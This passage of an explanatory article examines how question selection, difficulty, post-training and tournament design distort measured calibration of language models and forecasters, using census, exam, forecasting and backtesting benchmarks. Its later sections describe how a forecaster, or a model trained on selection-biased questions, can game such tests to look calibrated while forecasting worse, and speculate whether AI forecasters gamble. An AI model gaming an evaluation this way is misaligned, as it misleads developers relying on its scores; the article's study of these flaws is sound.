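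Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Some reasoning models had probably memorised the tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still averaged 53.1% confidence and 54.5% accuracy, so good calibration didn't require memorising the tables.

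LifeEval also shows how difficulty alone affects calibration. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence and were right less than 10% of the time. Within 20 years, they averaged 81% confidence and 92% accuracy. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence as the questions got harder, while DeepSeek-R1 lowered its almost as much as it should have. A model like Claude Haiku 3 will look overconfident on any hard test, even if the test-maker ignored the answers when choosing questions. On LifeEval, the overconfidence is a real fault, because the question states how precise the guess must be.

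### Exams written for people

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on many existing multiple-choice tests, including school and professional exam questions. Their largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA. This is consistent with the selection effect, because TruthfulQA's questions were filtered using a different model that wrote its own answers, while Kadavath and colleagues' models could see the options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

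They also tested a model after post-training with human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. It looked badly calibrated on three tests, but a single temperature adjustment, which divided the model's log-odds by 2.5, largely corrected this. On a two-option question, this adjustment would turn 99% confidence into 86% and 90% into 71%, and leave 50% unchanged. Mild selection of questions is unlikely to explain overconfidence like this, since it would hardly lower accuracy on near-certain answers.

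Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested post-training more thoroughly in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave exam questions from MMLU to the base and tuned versions of six open models. Average calibration error, counting the probabilities of all four options, was about 6% for the base models and 19% for the tuned ones. Formatting the prompt as a chat raised the error to 22%. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%. Since every version answered the same questions, question selection can't have caused the difference.

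Models' overconfidence seems to come partly from trusting their own answers too much. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, the model gave it a probability of being true that averaged 16 points higher than when the same answer came from the user. In their study, they presented each of the four options in turn as something the model had already said, including the three wrong ones, while the census researchers asked only for the chance of an outcome. This may help to explain why asking for a percentage worked badly in their study but well on the census questions.

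Theory also gives a reason to expect post-training to affect calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that learning to predict text can make a base model calibrated about the meaning of its answers, if it can predict from the question what it is likely to answer. The argument doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, so calibration may or may not survive it.

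But post-training doesn't make every model overconfident on every exam. On reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested averaged 82% confidence and 94% accuracy. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they averaged 91% confidence and 96% accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of naturally occurring yes/no questions, they averaged 92% confidence and 82% accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on all three.

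The results on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school exam, varied much more between models. Four models got at least 95% right, and none was overconfident by more than 5 points. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence. All eleven were tested on the same 86 puzzles, which remained from an original 230 after the researchers dropped any that at least one model hadn't answered in a usable form. Whether a model looks overconfident on a set of questions therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are for that model.

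### The same models on three sets of facts

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on questions from three sources. SimpleQA includes only questions that OpenAI models got wrong at least some of the time. FaVIQ is based on questions from people looking for information, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions. The models first wrote their own answers and stated their confidence, then tried again with the right answer listed among three wrong ones. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

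| Question set | Right, own answer | Calibration error, own answer | Right, with options | Calibration error, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 35% | 45% | 73% | 4% |
| FaVIQ | 56% | 32% | 81% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 7% | 96% | 8% |

The averages for the nine models show the same pattern when the models wrote their own answers. Accuracy was 12% on SimpleQA, 43% on FaVIQ and 79% on TriviaQA, and calibration error was 70%, 48% and 13%, respectively.

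The set filtered with models produced the largest errors, which fits the selection explanation, but GPT-4o's error was also large on FaVIQ, for which Chhikara describes no such filter. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 80% on SimpleQA and 88% on FaVIQ. A calibrated model with those averages would need a selection ratio of about 7 on SimpleQA and nearly 6 on FaVIQ to end up with GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the gap on SimpleQA could therefore have other causes, though the two sets differ in too many ways to work out how much the filter added.

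TriviaQA had the smallest errors, even though trivia writers know the answers and people tend to look overconfident on questions like these. The facts that surprise quiz writers may not be the ones models get wrong. Surprising facts get written about, so a language model may know them well even if most people don't. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training.

Listing answer options cut GPT-4o's calibration error on the same SimpleQA questions by more than 90%. Weaker models also improved, but their calibration errors were still as high as 37%. These results don't isolate the effect of SimpleQA's filter, because the filter used answers that models wrote without seeing options, and a model can fail to recall a prizewinner's name but still recognise it in a list.

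### Tests written to measure confidence

For *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), experienced quiz writers wrote 243 questions, each a series of clues that get easier and lead to one answer. In live matches, teams of people and models competed to buzz in first with the right answer. A team must be confident to buzz early, so the timing of a buzz reflects confidence as well as knowledge.

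In a separate survey on some of the questions, experienced players chose to buzz more than half the time when they knew the answer. Models did so less than 45% of the time, and they were usually more likely than people to buzz when wrong. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was 22% for GPT-4o and 78% for the much weaker Mistral 7B.

But the writers had chosen the clues to defeat a model. After each sentence, they could see what GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, guessed and how confident it was. Their instructions were to keep it wrong until the last sentence or two, and encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. When GPT-3.5 got one clue about a Chinese classic right, an editor rewrote the clue. The writers also made sure that most people could answer by the end.

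We therefore can't tell from Sung and colleagues' questions whether people are better calibrated than models in general. Favouring questions that models get confidently wrong can also worsen the models' discrimination, which may partly explain why they buzzed at the wrong moments. Still, some of the models' mistakes are hard to attribute to the question writers. One model answered a question about a work of philosophy with *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, and no human player gave an answer so far from the subject.

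*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 new multiple-choice questions that one author wrote without help from a language model. They cover spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The author knew all the answers, but the paper doesn't describe filtering the questions by whether models got them wrong.

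Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. It was right 76% of the time and underconfident on all four kinds of question, with a calibration error of 7%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had a calibration error of 34%, mostly from overconfidence. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 5%.

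Strong models usually gave 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, the chance rate for four options, but they were right noticeably more often than that, perhaps because the true answer was often the most ordinary one. If most kiosks in Madrid are green, a model that guesses green will beat chance unless the question's author deliberately picked odd kiosks. The volunteer got only 28% of these questions right, so any clues weren't obvious to a person in a hurry. ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard the models' underconfidence as safer than overconfidence in most uses.

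Hiremath and Hiremath's trap questions produced much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. One example is how long a frog takes to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The answer is eight days, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slide back. Answering without showing its reasoning, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 46% of the time and overconfident by 49 points. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was right 83% of the time and overconfident by 16 points.

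These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers could score only 574 of 1,368 responses. The rest lacked a usable answer or confidence level. A model that is unsure may hedge in words instead of giving a number, so the scored responses probably over-represent confident ones. The paper also reports calibration errors between 1% and 10%, which must be wrong because calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

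### Separating selection from the other causes

The next table orders the main results by how much the answers, or models' errors, could have influenced the choice of questions. A dash means the study didn't report a usable figure.

| Questions | How chosen | Who knew the answers | Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | Random draw | Researchers, who ignored them | Llama 3 70B, base | 70% | 63% | 20% |
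| Census incomes | Random draw | Researchers, who ignored them | Llama 3 70B, tuned | 69% | 91% | 27% |
| LifeEval | Systematic combinations | Researchers, who ignored them | Five reasoning models | 54% | 54% | 4% |
| LifeEval | Systematic combinations | Researchers, who ignored them | Six chat models | 53% | 67% | 15% |
| BoolQ | Naturally occurring questions | Probably not the askers | Eleven models | 82% | 92% | 11% |
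| FaVIQ | From people seeking information | Probably not the askers | GPT-4o | 56% | – | 32% |
| SAT reading | Written as an exam | Exam writers | Eleven models | 94% | 82% | 15% |
| TriviaQA | Written as trivia | Trivia writers | GPT-4o | 90% | – | 7% |
| ConfidenceBench | Written to test confidence | The author | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | – | 7% |
| Trap questions | Written to cause known errors | The authors | Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 95% | – |
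| GRACE | Clues that misled GPT-3.5 | Writers, who saw its errors | GPT-4o | – | – | 22% |
| SimpleQA | At least one wrong model answer in four | Writers, who saw the errors | GPT-4o | 35% | – | 45% |

The census figures for Llama are for lettered answers. The calibration errors measure the gap between the predicted chance of a high income and the share of people who had one, so they also include any tendency to overestimate or underestimate everyone's income. This is why the base model's error is larger than its 7 points of underconfidence.

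Calibration error doesn't rise steadily down the table. It is larger on real people's questions in FaVIQ than on trivia, and the SAT result comes from underconfidence. Difficulty seems to explain more of the pattern than question writers' knowledge of the answers, since large overconfidence mostly appears where accuracy is low. But difficulty and selection are hard to separate, because selecting questions a model gets wrong also makes a test harder.

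Questions selected because models fail them also don't always look harder. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined 894 medical questions that an earlier benchmark had marked as hard for this reason. They looked much like other questions from the same sources on the features measured, such as length and question type. The study measured accuracy, not confidence, but a model that based its confidence on such features would probably be about as confident on the hard questions as on the others.

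Longer reasoning has less consistent effects than post-training. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and its calibration error stayed between 7% and 8%, with differences smaller than the variation between runs. In Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment, asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason at length raised its accuracy from 46% to 74% and its mean confidence from 95% to 98%. The gap between the model's confidence and accuracy halved entirely because its accuracy improved.

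None of these experiments tests the same model on question sets that differ only in how they were selected. When the same model was tested on different sets, the sets also differed in subject and difficulty. When the questions stayed the same, the researchers changed the training, the answer format or the amount of reasoning. The census study shows that a tuned model can be overconfident even on unselected questions, but it has no selected set of census questions for comparison. Psychologists, by contrast, have been able to compare people on selected and random questions of equal difficulty.

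*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) comes closer by adding a red herring, an irrelevant but tempting detail, to tasks from a graduate economics exam and comparing models' answers with and without it. The red herring hurt performance most on tasks the models had rated as easy. The models could recognise the hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings were poor predictors of how often they would succeed. A test-maker looking for misleading questions could therefore find them among those a model considers easy, where its confidence gives little warning of mistakes.

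## Do live forecasting tournaments avoid the bias?

A live forecasting tournament asks about events that haven't happened yet, so its organisers can't pick questions by their answers. This removes the quiz writer's bias almost completely. A tournament can still give a misleading calibration score, because the organisers may know more than the forecasters, and because each season has few questions, and they are often linked.

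### How organisers make the questions

The best-known tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set hundreds of questions for five research teams, on topics ranging from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), most of the events were between a month and a year away, and IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and called its most accurate 2% superforecasters.

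Ambiguously worded questions caused trouble early on. On the podcast 3 Takeaways, a speaker from Good Judgment recalled a question about whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. Someone put a golden shovel in the ground and nothing else happened, which could count as Yes or No.

The forecasting site Metaculus takes questions from its users and tries to prevent such disputes. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask authors to define their terms, name a source that will settle the question, and say what happens if that source disappears. Authors should also consider whether a clairvoyant could answer the question. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails this test because countries now rarely declare war, so even a clairvoyant wouldn't know what counts as war. Volunteer moderators review each question, but only the site's staff can resolve it. Topics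 must interest at least some other users. Forecasting normally closes before anyone can know the outcome.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated most of this work. Every night its program collects questions from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with a preference for heavily traded questions. It also generates questions by filling in templates from data series, such as a question about whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. It drops questions that have already resolved or seem badly written. Every two weeks it draws a random set of the remaining questions, spread across sources and topics, for AI models to answer.

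### Why choosing uncertain questions does no harm

Forecasters usually state the chance that the answer will be Yes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 future events a 30% chance, and an editor picks the 50 that would make the best headlines. If the editor knows nothing relevant that the forecaster doesn't, the forecaster should still expect 15 of the 50 to happen. The selection ratio is then 1, regardless of which headlines the editor prefers.

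Selecting questions by confidence doesn't affect calibration, so IARPA's preference for uncertain questions doesn't either, but it does make a forecaster's Brier score worse. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 2% to 400 events, 30% to 300 and 60% to 300. If the organisers drop the 400 near-certain questions, the forecaster's average Brier score rises from 0.143 to 0.225. ForecastBench has a very different mix of questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that the market price was within 5 points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's market questions. We would therefore learn little about who forecasts better by comparing Brier scores between the two tournaments.

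Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) studied thousands of forecasters over three years of the IARPA tournament and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy (*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*). We would expect this if much of the overconfidence in quiz experiments came from the quizzes. But the researchers had designed the questions and the forecasters' interactions to improve the forecasts, and the volunteers were unusually keen, so the lack of question selection by people who knew the answers isn't the only possible explanation.

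### When the organisers know more than the forecasters

Organisers can bias a test without knowing any outcomes if they have better information than the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 1,000 events, and 50 of them will happen. Better-informed organisers know that 900 of the events have only a 1% chance and the other 100 have a 41% chance. They discard the 900 as too certain. About 41 of the remaining 100 events happen, so a forecaster who was calibrated on the full list appears badly calibrated.

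This bias especially affects AI models without access to news. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, for example, included a question on whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Organisers are more likely to ask that when a filing already seems plausible, and a model whose training ended earlier may lack the news that makes it seem so. Metaculus gives its own bots a summary of recent news, which should narrow the information gap between them and the organisers.

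The gap between what question authors and forecasters know can be even wider on Manifold, a site where people post questions about their own lives. Paleka and colleagues give the example of "Will I go to the gym today?", whose author knows more than any forecaster and can also decide the answer.

ForecastBench gives forecasters the latest market price as of the day it builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus compared the benchmark's baseline models with and without that price, on an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged as their forecast. The comparison shows how much information in the market price the models otherwise lacked, but it doesn't measure selection bias.

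### Learning a platform's habits

The share of questions that resolve Yes depends on what organisers ask about and how they word the questions. Fewer questions about protests in Niger will resolve Yes if they require a 10% rise than if any rise counts. A forecaster who notices the organisers' habits can become calibrated without knowing much about the events.

Suppose 30% of a platform's questions resolve Yes. Someone who answers 30% every time, without reading the questions, is perfectly calibrated. If the organisers reword a random half of the questions to ask whether the event will *fail* to happen, half of all the questions will resolve Yes, and the same forecaster will be off by 20 points. A calibrated forecaster who judged each event individually would subtract their forecasts for the reworded questions from 100% and stay calibrated.

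Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice about the world, but the right amount of extra weight depends on how often the organisers choose to ask about changes that will happen.

ForecastBench's questions come from sources that cover very different subjects. The table is based on the breakdown that Paleka and colleagues took from the original paper.

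| Source | Kind | Questions | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED (conflicts and protests) | Data series | 3,220 | Security and defence, 3,220 |
| Polymarket | Market | 914 | Sports, 468 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting site | 722 | Science and technology, 172 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Data series | 509 | Economics and business, 509 |
| Wikipedia | Data series | 428 | Health and biology, 215 |
| Manifold | Market | 372 | Other, 151 |
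| FRED (economic data) | Data series | 166 | Economics and business, 166 |
| DBnomics | Data series | 52 | Environment and energy, 52 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting site | 19 | Other, 6 |
| Total | | 6,402 | Security and defence, 3,353 |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the benchmark leans heavily towards security and defence, which is true of its question bank, where ACLED supplies half of the questions. The tests lean that way much less because Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each source where they can, which reduces ACLED's share of the ordinary questions to roughly a ninth.

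The difference between template and market questions matters more. On a template question, a forecaster can look up how often the series has risen by 10% and give that figure, which will be well calibrated as long as the future resembles the past. Market questions more often concern one-off events with no such record. A model could be calibrated on template questions but badly overconfident on market questions, and a pooled calibration score would partly hide the overconfidence.

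### A hundred cardinals

Question design can reward an uninformative forecast even when nobody has inside knowledge. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question on whether each one will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing gives every cardinal a 1% chance. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated whoever wins, because exactly one of the 100 questions resolves Yes.

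Another forecaster, who follows Vatican politics, gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95 cardinals. One of the five front-runners becomes pope, which is 20% of that group rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster has a larger calibration error than the person who knew nothing.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination | Chance given to the winner |
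|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 points | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Five front-runners at 10% | 1.0 point | 0.0085 | 0.98 | 10% |

Every other measure in the table favours the second forecaster. The first forecaster was perfectly calibrated because the organisers asked about all 100 cardinals, which fixed the share of Yes answers at 1% in advance. If they had asked only about the five front-runners, as a news editor might, the first forecaster would have been off by 19 points and the second by 10.

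The second forecaster may not have made a mistake. Only one cardinal can win, so the share of winners among the five front-runners had to be either 0% or 20%, and a forecast of 10% for each could not match it. If one of the five front-runners won in half of all such elections, 10% would be exactly right over the long run, but a tournament that covers a single election can't show this.

### One election, many questions

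The same difficulty affects any tournament in which many outcomes depend on one event, as every toss in the coin-urn case depended on one draw. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 predicting American politics and economics in 2025. Many answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November.

For example, suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning the election, and each of 100 policies has a 90% chance of going ahead if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do. An honest forecaster gives each policy 50%. A gambler assumes a Republican win and gives each one 90%. The table shows what each forecaster should expect.

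| Forecaster | Calibration error, Republican win | Calibration error, Democratic win | Brier score, Republican win | Brier score, Democratic win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50% | 40 points | 40 points | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gambler, 90% | 0 points | 80 points | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The honest forecaster looks badly calibrated whoever wins, while the gambler has an even chance of looking perfectly calibrated. On average the gambler's Brier score is much worse, 0.41 against 0.25, but a leaderboard shows only the scores from the election result that occurred. If the organisers phrased half of the questions so that a Republican win made Yes less likely, about half of the answers would be Yes under either president, and the honest forecaster's 50% forecasts would look well calibrated.

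Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to having gambled in this way, choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance of each answer being right. They say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do the same. But if many models with different leanings enter a tournament, the top one may have won because a confident guess happened to come true, even if nobody intended a gamble.

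ForecastBench also links its questions by asking about each data series at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that the same underlying question can return in later rounds. One surprising year of protests in Niger could therefore count against a forecaster many times.

### Questions that drop out

Organisers sometimes void a question because they can't tell what the answer should be. Some outcomes are more likely than others to cause an argument, so the voided questions aren't a random sample, and leaving them out can distort measured calibration. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events. Thirty of them happen, but ten of those are debatable, and the organisers void them. That leaves 20 events out of 90, or 22%, and the forecaster seems to have overestimated by 8 points. If the organisers instead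 voided questions where little had happened, the forecaster would seem to have underestimated. When Metaculus compared bots with people in spring 2026, it left out annulled questions and any with other resolution problems. Both sides lost the same questions, so the comparison may still be fair, but the measured calibration of both could have shifted.

Questions with distant deadlines cause a similar problem. A question like "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day, but usually can't resolve No until the deadline. If 100 such questions each have a 30% chance of resolving Yes, spread evenly over five years, about six will have resolved Yes after the first year and none will have resolved No. Anyone who then checked calibration using only the resolved questions would find that 30% forecasts came true every time. Karger and colleagues keep unresolved questions in the test by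 scoring them against the latest crowd forecast, but until a question resolves, forecasters get credit for agreeing with the crowd.

Organisers can also resolve a question wrongly, as Polymarket has done more than once. If 2% of resolutions are wrong at random, a forecaster who is correctly 99.9% sure will seem right only 97.9% of the time. Paleka and colleagues show that such errors can reward dishonesty under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes very heavily. A forecaster may score better by never going above, say, 98% than by reporting what they believe.

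### How AI and human forecasters compared in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

However, the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to treating these old forecasts as a live competitor. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions from the human round had resolved.

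Metaculus has bots and people forecast the same questions in the same season and hides the people's forecasts from the bots. In mid-2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*) and 0.26 points that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

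These results all measure accuracy rather than calibration alone. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083. The square of the root-mean-square calibration error can't exceed the Brier score, so that error could have been anywhere from zero to 29 points. Small samples also make it difficult to check calibration directly. The spring comparison on Metaculus included 63 Yes/No questions, which would give about 13 per group if sorted into five equal groups. In a group where the true chance was 30%, the standard error of the observed frequency would be about 13 points, even if the outcomes were independent.

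Good calibration on ForecastBench's market questions may also reflect the market prices more than the forecaster's skill. If the prices are well calibrated, an entrant who copies them will be too. Dominus found that 67% of one leading entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, though a forecaster could also reach such figures independently. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

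Strong results on tournament questions may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional tournament questions, but argues that researchers still need to learn how its performance declines on less traditional ones. One example is how a Democratic victory at the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will observe the market under both outcomes.

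## What goes wrong when forecasting questions are written after the event?

Live tournaments take months or years to produce results, so a developer who wants to compare five versions of a model this week will usually test them on past events instead, which is called backtesting. Language models suit this because their training data stops at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. In September 2025, a researcher can ask a model trained on text up to April 2025 to forecast the events of June 2025, and grade its answers the same day.

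A backtest can fail because the model has access to information about the outcomes. That information may be in its training data, a problem that *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) tries to measure, or a search engine may return it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes a search limited to dates before the end of January 2026 that returned the medal winners of an Olympic ski race in February. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) checked its own backtest for leaks through search and found little effect on its scores. But even a model with no information from after its cutoff can get a misleading score, because the people choosing the questions know how events turned out.

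*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's comparisons up to May of that year, notes that most claims that bots matched the best human forecasters came from backtests, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced those results.

### Choosing old questions because they have resolved

The simplest backtest takes questions that people asked on forecasting sites and keeps those that now have an answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 can grade it. She would have turned 100 in April 2026. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been open and the researcher would have left it out. A backtest in 2025 can therefore include this question only if the answer is No.

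Other questions can enter a dataset only if the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues found one in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, which collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. It asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, so it could not have resolved to No until then. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, so a forecaster who knew the grading date could deduce their answers. In a second dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

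Shares of this size distort a calibration score only moderately. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each affected question and they all resolve Yes. Each of those forecasts is 70 points too low. This adds 2.7 points to the gap between the average forecast and the share of Yes answers if the affected questions make up 3.8% of the test, and 7 points if they make up 10%. Questions like the one about the Queen would offset part of this increase.

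The remedy is to use a question only if the researcher could have checked every possible answer by the grading date. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, took questions from Metaculus and Manifold only if they resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and had originally been due to do so. This left just over 500 questions, of which 242 passed a quality check.

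A few hundred questions aren't many for a calibration test, and the supply is shrinking. Developers now release models sooner after their knowledge cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves fewer months of events to ask about. Forecasting sites also produce many questions of little general interest. In every month of the second half of 2024, more than half of the questions that resolved on Manifold had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many researchers therefore now write their own questions.

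### Writing questions from the news

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, automated the writing of questions after the event for a benchmark called Daily Oracle. Their program picks six news articles for each day. A language model reads each article and writes two Yes/No questions and two four-choice questions, phrased as if the events were still to come. It also makes up the three wrong options for each four-choice question, after seeing the right answer. Another model scores the questions on seven criteria, such as whether the wording gives the answer away. By the end of 2024, the program had produced 31,510 questions about the previous five years.

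One Daily Oracle question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on the 20400 block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. The answer is Yes. Before the event, nobody would have had a reason to ask about that street, and a sensible forecaster would have thought the event very unlikely. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this judgement subjective.

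News reports favor events that happened, which can greatly distort measured calibration. Suppose 1,000 events each have a 5% chance, and 50 of them happen. If all 50 become questions, but only 95 of the 950 that didn't happen do, the test has 145 questions and 34% of them resolve Yes. A forecaster who correctly gave each event 5% would look badly calibrated on this test.

The selection formula also applies here, with events that happened in place of wrong answers. The table shows how often a calibrated forecaster's predictions come true when events that happened are 10 or 100 times more likely to become questions than events that didn't.

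| Forecast | Come true, 10 times likelier | Come true, 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 98% | over 99% |

All the forecasts look too low, which makes the forecaster look overconfident below 50% and underconfident above it. A 5% forecast means 95% confidence in No, but in the middle column No is right only 66% of the time, so the forecaster looks overconfident by 29 points. Events forecast at 80% happen 98% of the time, so there the forecaster looks underconfident by 18 points. Forecasts on a test full of surprising events will mostly be low, so such a test will tend to make good forecasters look overconfident.

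Leaving questions out can have the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 struggling companies a 10% chance of closing within a year, and ten of them close. If the questions are written from later news that covers only the survivors, the test will have 90 questions, all about companies that stayed open. The forecaster's 10% will look too high, even though it was accurate for the full 100.

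### Exploiting the method

A forecaster that knows how the researchers wrote the questions can adjust its answers for the selection. If events that happened were ten times as likely to become questions as events that didn't, the forecaster can multiply the odds of each event by ten, answering 34% when it believes the probability is 5%. This adjustment makes it perfectly calibrated on the test, but much less accurate when forecasting events that weren't selected this way.

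| Forecast for events with a 5% chance | Brier score on the test | Brier score in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.313 | 0.048 |
| 34% | 0.226 | 0.134 |

Lower scores are better, so the forecaster whose real predictions are nearly three times as bad does better on the test. Even without intending to cheat, a developer who trains a model on thousands of such questions, or keeps whichever version scores best on them, will end up with a model that treats odd details as a sign that the event happened.

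Paleka and colleagues tested how much a program could learn from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions in a dataset and tested it on the later ones without giving it any news. The model's original training data predated the events, and they believe it was too weak to really forecast.

| Questions | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy |
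|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| Rebuilt version of Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus, Yes/No | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold, Yes/No | 50% | 59% |

The paper reports its first result inconsistently. The main text gives accuracy of over 80% on Yes/No questions, while the appendix, which describes the experiment in detail, gives up to 80% on four-choice questions. The table uses the appendix's version. Accuracy of 80% is 30 points better than guessing on Yes/No questions and 55 points better on four-choice questions.

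Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the questions using Dai and colleagues' method with a newer model and better instructions. This removed a little under half of DeBERTa's advantage over guessing. Its 55% on the rebuilt four-choice questions is much further above chance than the 55% on Metaculus's Yes/No questions, although the two formats aren't directly comparable.

The wrong options may explain much of DeBERTa's success. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that options invented by a language model may be less likely to happen than the true answer. A model trained on thousands of examples could learn to recognise invented options without any information about the events.

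Larger models without this training did worse. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 52% of four-choice questions from 2024 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62%, also without news articles. The comparison is rough because DeBERTa's test questions may have come from a different period. But it suggests that the patterns mostly help a program trained on the same kind of questions, and that such a program could outrank a much better forecaster.

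The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration, but learning these patterns could make a model look less overconfident, just as memorising answers can. The same questions could therefore make a model trained on them look better than it is, and one not trained on them look worse.

### Adding questions with the opposite outcome

One partial fix is to pair each question with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had a language model change the key names in a question but keep its theme. For example, a question about schools closing in Nevada might become one about schools closing in Washington. They then used an AI search service to find the true answers, with an error rate below 5% in their checks, and produced a set of 2,621 questions.

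Dai and colleagues balance their Yes/No questions more directly, by telling the model to write one question answered Yes and one answered No for every article. One of their No questions is whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's hush-money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. The model seems to have negated a fact from the article, and the phrase "someone other than" may be a clue that the answer is No.

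Twins prevent a forecaster from doing well by always answering Yes, but they don't restore calibration. Suppose each original question and its twin describe events with a 5% chance, and that every original resolves Yes and every twin No. Half the questions then resolve Yes, so sensible 5% forecasts are 45 points too low. Each original would need 19 twins to bring the share of Yes answers down to 5%, and a researcher would have to know the true chance of such events to calculate that number.

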